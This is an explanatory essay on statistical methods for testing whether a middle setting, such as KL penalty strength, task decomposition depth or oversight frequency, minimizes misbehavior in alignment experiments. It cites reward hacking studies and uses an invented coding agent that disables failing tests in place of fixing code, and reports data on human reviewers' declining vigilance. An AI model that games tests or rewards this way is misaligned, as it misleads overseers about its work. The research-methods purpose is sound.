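# Testing whether an intermediate setting minimizes misbehavior in alignment experiments

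## What it means to claim that a middle setting is best

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. In much of the field, researchers train or run a language model under controlled conditions, count how often it misbehaves, and look for conditions that make misbehavior rarer. Many of these conditions vary by degree, such as how much of a model's work a human reviews. Researchers often report that a moderate amount works best, and that misbehavior is more common with either less or more.

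A report that a middle setting is best describes the shape of a curve. This is a stronger claim than it sounds because it covers what happens on either side of the recommended value as well as at the value itself.

### What an experiment consists of

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. The team trained open language models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes that let a model collect its reward without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. The team then tested the trained models separately for misbehavior. They did this with the KL penalty, a part of the training explained below, set to 0, 0.005 and 0.02.

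The setting is the quantity that the researchers vary, and the misbehavior rate is the share of test cases in which a model does the unwanted thing. On the Frame Colleague test, for instance, one small model had a misbehavior rate of 18 percent both with no KL penalty and with the largest one.

We can't conclude from those two numbers that the penalty makes no difference, because training involves chance. A run is one independent execution of the whole procedure with its own random seed, a number that fixes the computer's random choices, such as the order in which the model sees its training data. In another part of the same project, Golechha and colleagues trained the same small model twice and changed only the seed. Its misbehavior rate on Frame Colleague was 65 percent in one run and 39 percent in the other. If the two runs had also differed in some setting, a reader would naturally have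 attributed the 26-point difference to that setting.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report that they spent weeks comparing training recipes for a model that reasons in Greek before they trained one recipe three times with different seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent, a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 4.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst runs was larger than every difference between recipes that they had been trying to explain. A longer test would not have solved the problem. They put the uncertainty from having only 1,000 test questions at plus or minus 3.4 points, and the variation from training at about twice that.

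Accuracy varies less between training runs in other projects. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), most standard deviations in accuracy between seeds are between one and three points, though one reaches 6.9. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three near-identical runs ended within about two points of one another in accuracy. The two Frame Colleague runs suggest that misbehavior can vary much more, but two runs are little evidence of how much.

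### Three settings that researchers turn up and down

The KL penalty is used in reinforcement learning, where a model produces responses, receives a score for each, and shifts toward those that scored well. KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. It is an average over the responses the model now gives. A response that is ten times likelier than under the reference contributes 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, and one whose probability has not changed contributes nothing. The KL penalty subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a weight β, from the reward. At a β of 0.02, making a response ten times likelier reduces the reward by about 0.05 points.

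Developers use the penalty because the score often only approximates what they want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when a second model does the scoring, a model that maximizes the score alone may exploit the scorer's errors. Lowering β toward zero leaves the model free to concentrate on the highest-scoring responses, including those scored highly by mistake. Raising β keeps the model near its starting point, which also limits what it can learn. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent and undid a reduction in reward hacking that training had otherwise produced. Some recent large training efforts, listed in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), work without the penalty.

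Decomposition depth is how finely someone breaks a task into subtasks before models carry it out. At one extreme a single model call handles the whole task, and at the other each step gets its own call. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the fine extreme on a puzzle that takes just over a million moves. Each call handled one move, and several calls voted on every move so that the system could correct errors immediately. Finer splitting also creates more places where something can go wrong. Past some point, according to Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, it imposes milestones where an agent loses coordination if it stops.

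Oversight granularity is how often, or in how small units, someone checks a model's work. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) treats it as a number k, with a label on every k-th step. At k = 1 the supervisor judges nearly every step, and at a large enough k only the final outcome. More frequent checks leave less unexamined, but they take more labor, and people tire of them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the reviewers wrote fewer comments. Yu, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the code may have improved. Better code can't explain the result of an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which planted one dangerous command among the requests that each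 of 1,053 paid testers had to approve or block. Testers blocked about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for replacing such approvals with an automatic check, but the drop is large.

Raising any of these settings improves one thing and worsens another, but the best value need not lie in between. If we take the review figures at face value, a reviewer who sees every command and has tired to a 5 percent catch rate stops 5 percent of all dangerous commands, while one who sees only every third command and stays at a 17 percent catch rate stops just under 6 percent. With slightly milder fatigue, checking every command would stop more of them.

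The same thing happens in a formula. Suppose that splitting a task into d subtasks produces a misbehavior rate of 16/d + c·d percent, where the first term shrinks with finer splitting and the second grows. The rate is lowest at d = √(16/c). If c is 1, the minimum is at four subtasks. If c is 0.05, it is at about 18, and a researcher who tries values from 1 to 16 will see the rate fall across the whole range. Both effects are present in both cases, but whether the rate turns upward within the range anyone would use depends on their sizes, and researchers can find that out only by measuring.

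### Five curves

The arithmetic from here on uses an invented example. A coding agent sometimes disables a failing test instead of fixing the program. Researchers split its tasks into 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 subtasks and record how often this happens. The true misbehavior rates, meaning the averages over infinitely many runs, are 20, 15, 12, 14 and 18 percent respectively. The standard deviation between runs is 4 percentage points, which is toward the noisy end of the range of accuracy figures above but well within it.

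The researchers do not know the true rates. Before the experiment, at least five kinds of curve are possible, and these invented figures give one of each, in percent:

| Curve | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 | Depth 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Fall, then plateau | 20 | 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| U-shape (the running example) | 20 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
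| Rise | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| No effect | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A curve is monotone if, as the setting increases, it either never rises or never falls. Every row except the U-shape is monotone, including the one with a plateau, a stretch where changing the setting further makes no difference. If the outcome is desirable, such as accuracy, the curves are flipped upside down, and a best middle setting shows up as an inverted U.

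Monotone curves do occur in practice. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the solution to a word game in progressively harder places and counted how often models read it. The rate fell as the hiding places got harder. Two of the five models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any of the five harder ones. A misbehavior rate cannot go below zero, so the curve for any countermeasure that works well enough must eventually flatten.

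This fall followed by a plateau is the curve most often mistaken for a U-shape. In the table, the two rows are identical up to depth 4 and differ only in the last two columns. An experimenter who has found a good value at depth 4 has little reason to do many runs at greater depths.

Chance can also make a middle setting look best. Suppose the true pattern is the plateau, and the researchers do one run at each depth. If the variation between runs follows a bell curve, the lowest measured rate will be at a middle depth (2, 4 or 8) about 70 percent of the time. More runs barely help, because depths 4, 8 and 16 are truly tied. One of them has to come out lowest, and two of the three are in the middle, so even with a thousand runs at each depth, a middle setting has the lowest measured rate two times in three. Fitting a smooth curve can make the problem worse, because the usual choice, a parabola,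 cannot level off and stay level, as Simonsohn (2025) points out in *Bending Over Backwards*.

A small experiment can also easily miss a real rise in misbehavior. If the U-shape in the running example is real, a single run at depth 8 will show less misbehavior than a single run at depth 4 more than a third of the time, and a single run at depth 16 will do so about one time in seven.

The shape of the curve affects how a team should choose a setting. If the curve levels off, a team unsure where the plateau starts can go well past it and lose only money and time. If the curve has a true minimum, going past it increases misbehavior. In the running example, moving from depth 4 to depth 16 raises the misbehavior rate from 12 to 18 percent, which is 600 additional incidents in every 10,000 tasks. A team in that position needs to know roughly where the minimum is and check again when it changes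 models, because the minimum may move.

Believing that too much oversight backfires gives people a reason to review less. If misbehavior actually levels off beyond some amount of review, cutting back to that amount saves effort without increasing misbehavior. But the same cut lets more misbehavior through if misbehavior keeps falling as review increases, and the people who made the cut will think they have reduced it.

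### Two claims, each with its own evidence

Claiming that misbehavior is lowest at a middle setting means claiming that it falls as the setting increases from its lowest value, then rises as the setting increases further. The curve need not have any other particular form, and its two sides need not be symmetric or equally steep. *Two Lines*, Simonsohn's journal article on testing for such shapes, describes a U-shape hypothesis as implying "merely a change of sign".

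The claim that a middle setting is best needs separate evidence that misbehavior falls before that setting and that it rises afterward. In the running example, the researchers could do a hundred runs at depth 1 and a hundred at depth 4, and show convincingly that splitting the task into four helps, but they would still know nothing about depth 16. Testing whether all five depths have the same misbehavior rate has a similar weakness, because a high rate at depth 1 is enough to produce a positive result even if misbehavior never rises again. The whole claim is only as well supported as its weaker half. When the claim is that "too much" of something is harmful, the weaker half tends to be the rise, which is also the more newsworthy part.

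Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2014), in *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges*, applied this principle to a psychology paper which had reported that sports teams do better with more top talent up to a point, and worse beyond it. The original researchers agreed to reanalyze their data by fitting one straight line to the lower levels of talent and another to the higher levels. Both the rise and the decline held up in basketball. In soccer, the rise was very clear (p < .001, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a slope less than once in a thousand times), but the decline had a p-value of .53, which could easily occur if extra talent made no difference. The original analysis had reported an inverted U for both sports. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, later made the principle a formal rule that the two slopes must have opposite signs and each be statistically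 significant on its own.

Few AI researchers have set in advance the standard that a middle setting must meet against each extreme. Santos (2026) did so in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, a study of AI agents that work out value-added tax. Two intermediate ways of dividing the work got 83 percent of cases right, compared with 72 percent for the coarsest division and 77 percent for the finest. The lead over the finest division did not meet Santos's standard, so the paper reports the hypothesis that a middle setting is best as unsupported.

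## Stating the claim so that the experiment can refute it

Hardly any result could count against the statement that a moderate depth works best. Depth 2 is moderate and so is depth 8, and if misbehavior keeps falling all the way to depth 16, someone can always suggest that the harm begins at 32. Researchers avoid this by writing the whole claim down before the first run. For the running example, the coding agent that sometimes disables a failing test, it could look like this:

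> When this model works on tasks drawn at random from this collection, the share of tasks in which it disables a failing test falls from depth 1 to a minimum between depths 2 and 8. The share then rises, and is at least 3 percentage points higher at depth 16 than at depth 4.

A claim that the experiment can refute specifies the outcome, the population of tasks and models, the region where the turning point should fall, the direction of change on each side of it, and the smallest rise in misbehavior that would matter.

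### The parts of the claim

The outcome needs a denominator as well as a definition. Suppose the agent never disables more than one test per task, and the true rates per task are 20, 15, 12, 14 and 18 percent, which form a U-shape. The rates per subtask are then 20, 7.5, 3, 1.8 and 1.1 percent, which fall steadily because deeper tasks have more subtasks, with sixteen at depth 16. Either denominator is defensible, but a researcher who chooses after seeing both results can report whichever shape is more interesting.

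The population matters because an average can follow a pattern that none of its parts follows. Suppose half the tasks are long and half are short. As the tasks are split further, the rate falls from 36 to 24, 14, 10 and 8 percent on the long ones and rises from 4 to 6, 10, 18 and 28 percent on the short ones. The averages are again 20, 15, 12, 14 and 18 percent. The claim above is true of this collection, yet neither kind of task has a best middle depth. The team should split the long tasks into sixteen and leave the short ones whole, which would bring the overall rate down to 6 percent instead of 12. Pooling several models can mislead in the same way. Researchers who mean their claim to hold for each model, or for each kind of task, need to state that and do enough runs to check each one.

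The region given for the turning point must stop short of both ends of the range of settings. Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, define a U-shape as a curve that is falling at the start of a chosen interval and rising at the end. The natural interval is the range of the data, but they suggest a narrower one to ensure that the turn is more than a marginal effect at the edge.

*Testing monotonicity via local least concave majorants* (2014) measures how far a U-shaped curve departs from a steady fall by subtracting its minimum from its value at the right-hand end. In the running example, this rise is 18 minus 12, or 6 points. The smallest rise that matters is a practical judgment; three points might well be enough to make a team stop splitting. Unless the claim specifies this threshold, no experiment can refute it, because no finite experiment can exclude a rise of a hundredth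 of a point. The threshold also helps when a very large experiment detects a rise too small to matter.

### Every monotone curve belongs in the null hypothesis

A null hypothesis is what researchers must reject before they count their claim as supported. If the claim is that an intermediate setting minimizes misbehavior, the null hypothesis must include every monotone relationship between the setting and misbehavior, even a sharply curved one.

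*Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models* (2012) gives the formal version for one direction. A curve f falls somewhere if there are two settings, x₁ below x₂, with f(x₁) greater than f(x₂). One such pair refutes "never falls", and one pair with the opposite ordering refutes "never rises". A U-shape needs a pair of each kind, with the fall coming first. Lind and Mehlum's null hypothesis is therefore that the curve is not falling at the low end, or not rising at the high end, or both.

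Many analyses test a much weaker claim, that the curve is not a straight line. The plateau from the previous section (20, 15, 12, 12 and 12 percent) satisfies that claim even though misbehavior never rises. With 20 runs at each depth and the same variation between runs as before, a standard test for curvature that treats each doubling of depth as one step would correctly reject a straight line about 97 percent of the time.

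*Investigating the double-edged sword effect of GenAI use on international students’ school adjustment* (2026) contains this mistake. It reports a significant curvature term (p < .01) as confirming an inverted U between students' use of generative AI and their sense of belonging at school. But the paper describes belonging as slightly lower with moderate use and much lower with heavy use, which is a steepening decline with no turning point.

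A researcher could also make the U-shape the null hypothesis, as *Testing nonparametric shape restrictions* (2019) does. This is a reasonable way to look for evidence against a U that theory already predicts, but a poor way to support one. Five noisy runs will usually fit a U, a plateau and a flat line equally well, so a small experiment would usually fail to reject the U even if the true shape were one of the others.

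### A minimum of misbehavior, or a balance between two goals

Researchers who measure misbehavior usually measure usefulness too, and often recommend a setting based on both. The invented figures below show what can happen as the KL penalty increases through five values.

| | Penalty 1 (lowest) | Penalty 2 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior (%) | 30 | 20 | 13 | 9 | 7 |
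| Task success (%) | 90 | 88 | 82 | 70 | 50 |
| Success − misbehavior | 60 | 68 | 69 | 61 | 43 |
| Success − 0.25 × misbehavior | 82.5 | 83 | 78.75 | 67.75 | 48.25 |
| Success − 3 × misbehavior | 0 | 28 | 43 | 43 | 29 |

Misbehavior falls with each increase in the penalty, but success minus misbehavior peaks at penalty 3. A paper could therefore truthfully report that a moderate penalty gave the best overall result, and a careless reader would conclude that a stronger penalty makes the model behave worse. Penalty 3 is the best trade-off between success and misbehavior, but it is not an interior minimum, which would require misbehavior to rise again at higher penalties.

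The location of a trade-off optimum depends on the weight given to misbehavior, meaning how many points of success someone would give up to avoid one point of misbehavior. At a weight of 0.25 the best setting is penalty 2, and at a weight of 3 penalties 3 and 4 tie. In the table, going from penalty 1 to penalty 2 lowers success by 2 points and misbehavior by 10, so it is worthwhile at any weight above 0.2. The next three steps are worthwhile at weights above roughly 0.86, 3 and 10, respectively. The lowest penalty is therefore best for someone with a weight of 0.1, and the highest is best for someone with a weight of 12. More runs would make the percentages more precise, but someone would still have to choose the weight.

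An outcome measure can also implicitly weigh misbehavior against success. For example, incidents per 100 successful tasks are 33, 23, 16, 13 and 14 for the five penalties. The rise from 13 to 14 comes entirely from the collapse in success, although the measure looks like a misbehavior rate with an interior minimum at penalty 4.

A trade-off optimum can be a sound engineering choice. Few people want a model that fails at half its tasks, and a team that settles on penalty 3 may be right. But a trade-off optimum and a true interior minimum lead to different advice when conditions change. If a new training method removed the loss of success, the team in this example should raise the penalty as far as it can, while a team with a true interior minimum should leave it where it is. The evidence required also differs, because a team claiming a trade-off optimum needs to measure both outcomes well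 and state how it weights them, but doesn't have to show that misbehavior rises.

### Deriving the curve from opposing mechanisms

A prediction about where misbehavior turns upward usually comes from a pair of opposing effects. In the running example, an agent with a whole task on its hands may lose track and disable a test to be finished with it, and splitting the task makes this rarer. An agent with one-sixteenth of the task may face a failing test that only a change in some other subtask could fix, and splitting makes this more common. If each incident has one cause, the two rates add up to the total:

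| Incidents (% of tasks) | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 | Depth 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent lost track | 17 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent lacked context | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

The total starts to rise when the second row rises by more than the first falls. Between depths 2 and 4, the first row falls by 4 points and the second rises by 1, so the total falls. Between depths 4 and 8, the first falls by 2 and the second rises by 4, so the total rises.

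If lack of context mattered less at great depths, the second row might instead be 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6. The two effects would still pull in opposite directions, but the total would be 20, 15, 12, 11 and 10 percent, which falls throughout and so isn't U-shaped. Two effects that change at constant rates can't produce a U-shape either, because the sum of two straight lines is a straight line.

The usual condition for a best middle setting is that each further increase brings less benefit and more harm than the one before, as stated in *Does the Employability Paradox Exist or Not?*, a study of whether employees with better prospects elsewhere are more likely to leave. This condition ensures that the curve turns at most once, and in the right direction, but not that it turns within the range anyone would use. With the earlier formula 16/d + c·d, the turn falls outside that range when c is small.

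If the curvature is reversed, the middle setting is the worst one. In *The U-shaped effect of logic multiplicity on organizational performance*, Capo, Rullani and colleagues (2025) studied 336 Californian hospitals that operate under several sets of institutional rules and values, such as those of the market and the state. They argue that as the number of sets grows, the friction among them levels off while the opportunities to combine their elements grow at an increasing rate, so performance should be worst in the middle. They call this growth exponential, although their own count of possible combinations (1, 6, 15, 28) grows only roughly quadratically. Their argument needs only that the growth accelerates. But it starts from one benefit and one cost, as the arguments for a best middle setting do, so saying that a setting has advantages and drawbacks doesn't predict any particular shape.

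Haans, Pieters and He (2016), in *Thinking about U*, reviewed 110 articles on such curves from a leading management journal and listed insufficient causal argument among the common faults. They recommend building the predicted curve from its underlying mechanisms. In 2020, Haans found that researchers mostly cited the article for its statistical advice and still rarely drew the mechanisms as graphs or explained the whole curve instead of one half. The half they leave unexplained tends to be the harmful one. *A multilevel review of curvilinear effects on the creative work of teams*, which covers 120 studies, found that researchers had explained the rise in creativity better than its later decline.

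Some management researchers have gone further and claimed that every good thing becomes harmful in excess, which would make the mechanisms almost unnecessary. Busse, Mahlendorf and Bode (2016) reject this claim in *The ABC for Studying the Too-Much-of-a-Good-Thing Effect*, calling the reversal "frequent but not omnipresent". The claim is also impossible to refute, because the reversal could always lie beyond the last setting tested.

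An explanation that combines two mechanisms is much more convincing when researchers measure each one separately, because infinitely many pairs of curves add up to the same total. Yang, Ma and Li (2023) did this with 622 employees in 57 teams in *The relationship between performance appraisal interval and employees’ proactive working behavior*. Employees with longer gaps between appraisals were more willing to wait for rewards, but also more uncertain. As the gap lengthened, willingness to wait rose more slowly and uncertainty rose faster. Adding the two gave an inverted U for initiative at work. The study was observational, so other differences between the employees could explain these results.

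An AI experiment can test the explanation better by intervening. The researchers could show every agent the whole program while still splitting the work, which should remove what the second row of the table describes. If misbehavior still rises at depth 16, their explanation of the rise is wrong, even if the U-shape is real.

### What a preregistration should fix

A preregistration is a dated document in which researchers record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data. For a claim about a middle setting, it should include the full claim, the settings, the number of runs at each, the rule for handling crashed runs, the exact test, and any variables the analysis will adjust for. It should also specify how the researchers will interpret each possible result.

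A preregistration that leaves out details of the analysis can be nearly worthless. Simonsohn examined a study which reported that workers are most creative when they use AI moderately. The preregistration specified a quadratic regression, which fits a parabola, but not which covariates (the variables to adjust for) it would include or how to interpret it. The curvature was significant in the published analysis but not in an analysis without covariates (p = .14).

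Researchers who choose an interpretation after seeing the results can make even the opposite of their prediction fit. *The more the better?* (2026) predicted that well-being at work is highest at moderate workloads. In the second of its two studies, the curve bent the other way (p = .07). The paper acknowledges that this contradicts the hypothesis but still presents it as a curvilinear relationship in which well-being is lowest at moderate workloads.

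The most important interpretation to settle in advance is what happens when only one side is significant, since this is a common result and a tempting one to round up. For the running example, the researchers could commit to this table, where "clear" means statistically significant:

| Depth 1 to 4 | Depth 4 to 16 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Clear fall | Clear rise, measured at 3 points or more | The data support the claim |
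| Clear fall | Clear rise, measured at under 3 points | Misbehavior turns upward, perhaps too little to matter |
| Clear fall | No clear rise, and the data exclude 3 points | The data refute the claim |
| Clear fall | No clear rise, but 3 points remains possible | Splitting into four helps; the effect of going further is unknown |
| No clear fall | Clear rise | Fine splitting does harm; depth 4 may be no better than depth 1 |
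| No clear fall | No clear rise | The data do not support the claim |

After a clear fall, the number of runs largely determines which of the two "no clear rise" rows applies. Suppose misbehavior is half a point higher at depth 16 than at depth 4, with the usual standard deviation of 4 points between runs. With 20 runs at each depth, the data exclude a true rise of more than about 2.6 points (a one-sided 95 percent limit), and the claim has failed. With five runs at each depth, the limit is about 5.2 points, so the same result cannot refute the claim.

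## Choosing the settings, the range and the controls

A team with money for 60 runs of the coding agent could do 20 runs at each of three depths, or four runs at each of fifteen. Testing fewer depths is better for confirmation because each comparison is more precise. With 20 runs at each depth, the measured difference between two depths has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 1.3 percentage points. With four runs at each, the standard error is 2.8 points, and the team could easily miss a true rise of 6 points. Testing more depths is better for exploration, when nobody knows where the curve bends and a rough picture is more useful than a precise comparison.

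### How to divide the runs

The best division of runs across settings depends on what the team is looking for. McClelland (1999), in *Representative and Efficient Designs*, explains this with two lines, one flat and one sloped, that cross in the middle of the range. Both lines predict the same result where they cross, so runs there can't distinguish them, and runs at the two ends distinguish them best. But a straight line and a bent one that share their endpoints differ most in the middle, and runs at the ends are useless for distinguishing them.

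*So you want to run an experiment, now what?* (List, Sadoff and Wagner, 2010) reports how to divide runs among settings, taking several of the shares from a 1997 article by McClelland. To measure a straight trend, researchers should put half the runs at each end of the range and none between. To measure curvature, they should put half in the middle and a quarter at each end, because the test compares the middle with the average of the two ends.

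A test for a U-shape has to measure both the fall and the rise precisely. The table gives the efficiency of five ways of dividing the runs among the settings, for estimating a trend and for estimating curvature. At an efficiency of 50 percent, a team needs twice as many runs as with the best division to get the same precision. The last column applies to the running example, with 60 runs and a standard deviation of 4 points between runs.

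| Share of runs (low, middle, high) | Efficiency for a trend | Efficiency for curvature | Standard error of the fall, and of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 100% | 0% | No measurement possible |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 50% | 100% | 1.26 points |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 67% | 89% | 1.26 points |
| 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 | 75% | 75% | 1.33 points |
| 0.29, 0.41, 0.29 | 59% | 97% | 1.25 points |

The last row is the best division for measuring both sides equally well, but it barely improves on equal thirds. Using more of the runs to measure the weaker side helps more. In the running example, the fall is 8 points and the rise is 6. With 20 runs at each depth, the rise is 4.7 times its standard error. With 10 runs at depth 1 and 25 at each of the others, the rise and the fall are each 5.3 times their standard errors.

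Settings with noisier results should also get more runs. For a comparison of two groups, List and colleagues recommend sample sizes proportional to the standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 6 points at depth 16 and 4 points at depth 4, the team should do three runs at depth 16 for every two at depth 4.

### When nobody knows where the curve turns

All of this assumes that the middle setting is close to the turning point. If the team had picked depth 2 as its middle setting, the true rise to depth 16 would be 3 points instead of 6, and detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs. The team could also miss a narrow dip. If only depth 4 had a lower rate, runs at depths 1, 8 and 16 would show a flat line.

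Spreading the 60 runs over all five depths, 12 at each, protects against this. It raises the standard error of a difference between two depths modestly, from about 1.3 to 1.6 points. But the team would have to pick the best of three middle depths after seeing the results, and the lowest of several noisy rates tends to look lower than it is (the winner's curse). The usual remedy is a small exploratory stage over many settings, followed by fresh runs at a few of them.

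Drug developers have the same difficulty when they look for a dose. Bornkamp, Bretz and Pinheiro (2013), in *Efficient statistical methodology for model-based design and analysis*, describe a method that the drug company Novartis uses. Before the trial, the team writes down several plausible curves relating dose to response and uses them to help choose the doses and the number of patients. After the trial, it tests for a response with a comparison suited to each curve, then estimates the right dose from the curve that fits best. Trials of this kind often have about five dose levels. *The MCP-Mod methodology*, a PAGE presentation on the same method, recommends four to seven active doses over a more than tenfold range. The EMA, the European drug regulator, puts the minimum at three distinct doses, including the placebo, to detect a response or identify its likely shape, and at four to fit a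 curve.

The coding team could borrow the planning step by drawing U-shaped curves with minimums at depths 2, 4 and 8, then checking that its planned runs would probably detect both the fall and the rise in each.

### Linear and logarithmic spacing

Five depths spaced evenly between 1 and 17 are 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. Only one of these is below 5, where the curve in the running example falls most. Doubling the depth each time gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. This logarithmic spacing suits any setting that varies over a tenfold range or more, unless researchers have reason to expect the turning point to be near the top of the range. The choice of scale also determines the middle of the range, which for 1 to 16 is 8.5 on a linear scale and 4 on a logarithmic one.

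Relabeling the settings can't create or remove a U-shape in the true curve, as long as the settings stay in the same order. For example, if misbehavior is higher at depths 1 and 16 than at depth 4, it is still higher at both ends when the researchers count doublings instead, which relabels depths 1, 4 and 16 as 0, 2 and 4.

A fitted parabola does change with the scale used for depth. In the first section's example, the rates fall steadily through 20, 17, 14, 11 and 8 percent. The five points lie on a straight line when plotted against the number of doublings. The best-fitting parabola against depth itself reaches its minimum at about depth 14 and then turns upward, although misbehavior never rises. A researcher could therefore report a best depth of 14 or no best depth, depending only on the scale.

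A setting of zero can't be placed on a logarithmic scale because zero has no logarithm. The UK AI Security Institute experiment described earlier, for example, used KL penalties of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. Researchers sometimes add a small constant to every value before taking logarithms, but the constant is arbitrary and changes any parabola fitted to the results. On a base-10 scale, adding 0.001 puts zero about 0.8 units below 0.005, while adding 0.00001 puts it about 2.7 units below. It is safer to treat "no penalty" as a separate condition and compare it directly with the others.

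### Endpoints that someone would use

The ends of the range are so informative that researchers have a reason to push them outward. McClelland advises keeping them within plausible limits, and gives an example from graduate admissions. The most efficient way to learn how a committee weighs test scores against grades is to use imaginary applicants with a perfect score and a grade average of zero, or the reverse. But no committee would ever meet such applicants, and experts may dismiss the exercise as irrelevant.

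An implausible endpoint can produce a meaningless rise in misbehavior. Suppose misbehavior levels off at 12 percent, as in the plateau example, and the team adds depth 256. Each agent now sees only a line or two of code, most tasks fail, and agents disable tests in 30 percent of tasks. The curve meets the definition of a U-shape, but nobody would split the work that far in practice. A broken model can also lower the rate, because a model that outputs gibberish disables no tests. If this happens at the lowest setting, it can hide a real fall in misbehavior as the setting increases.

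Researchers can deal with this by writing down in advance what counts as a usable setting, for example one where the agent completes at least 80 percent as many tasks as it does at its best setting. They can then use a few pilot runs to find how extreme the endpoints can be. If a setting turns out to be unusable, they should still report it but not use it as evidence for either side of the curve.

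### Double descent, a U that turned down again

A range can also be too narrow. Bornkamp and colleagues note that researchers running drug trials often used to test only a few doses over a narrow range, frequently near the top of the dose-response curve, and so learned little about lower doses. In one machine learning example, researchers tested too little of the upper end.

As a model gets more complex, its error on new data falls, then rises, then falls again once the model grows past the point where it can fit the training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019, and Nakkiran and colleagues showed it in modern deep networks the same year. For a long time, textbooks taught only the first fall and rise, a U-shape. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives the standard explanation for the U-shape, which is that a simple model misses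 real patterns and a complex one also learns the noise in its training data. According to *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026), the peak in error appears along several axes, including model width, training time and the amount of data, and it is higher when more of the training labels are wrong.

The earlier U-shape was real. Within the range that researchers had tested, the error fell and then rose. They were wrong to conclude that it would keep rising in even larger models.

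*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back to work about three decades before 2019, and explains it by effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent features of a model that its training data determine. This number rises with the parameter count until the model can just fit the data. Beyond that point, extra parameters spread the same information more thinly, so the number falls and the model generalizes better. On this account, a very large model is simpler by this measure than a medium-sized one. Replacing parameter count with effective dimensionality therefore changes the order of the models, and can change the shape of the curve.

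Double descent now looks less general than it first did. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that researchers no longer expect it when they use suitable regularization, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, such as stopping training early. It is also generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) reexamined one of the original demonstrations, Belkin's experiment on handwritten digits. The second descent in that experiment begins exactly at the network size where the initialization method changed, so it may well be an artifact of that change. The second descent in Belkin's random forests held up under the same reexamination.

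An alignment team should state the range with the claim ("between depths 1 and 16") and do a few exploratory runs at usable settings beyond the point where harm seems to begin.

### What else changes with the setting

Network size and initialization changed together in the digits experiment, and settings in alignment research also rarely change alone. This is a problem when the claim is about the setting itself and whatever changed with it could have produced the same curve.

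**KL penalty.** A stronger penalty reduces the realized KL divergence and can also slow learning. Suppose that after 500 training steps a model without a penalty solves 80 percent of tasks and misbehaves in 12 percent, while a heavily penalized one solves 60 percent and misbehaves in 6 percent. If the penalized model reaches the same 80 and 12 percent after 1,500 steps, the penalty only delayed the misbehavior. The control is to save copies of each model throughout training, record each copy's task reward and realized divergence, and compare models at equal reward as well as at equal steps. Comparing them at equal divergence tests only whether the penalty does anything besides keeping the model near its starting point. If the difference in misbehavior disappears in that comparison, the penalty may still be useful, since it is supposed to work by keeping the model close.

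**Decomposition depth.** Splitting a task into sixteen parts also means making sixteen model calls, usually with more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in total and less context for each call. No single sweep can hold all of these constant. If each call may use 1,000 tokens, depth 16 gets 16,000 tokens and depth 1 gets 1,000. If every depth gets 16,000 in total, the single call at depth 1 gets sixteen times as many tokens as each call at depth 16. The team can run the sweep both ways, and a U-shape that appears in both is unlikely to come from token counts. To control for the number of calls, the team can let the agent at depth 1 revise its work fifteen times. To control for context, it can give every agent the whole program, as in the intervention described earlier.

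The choice of control can reverse a result. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of getting one answer from several parallel attempts. Majority voting waits for every attempt and takes the most common answer, while the other method takes the answer from the attempt that finishes reasoning first. When both methods used the same number of attempts, voting did better on three of four models once there were enough attempts. When both used the same total number of reasoning tokens, taking the first answer did better at small token budgets, and on one model it did better at every budget.

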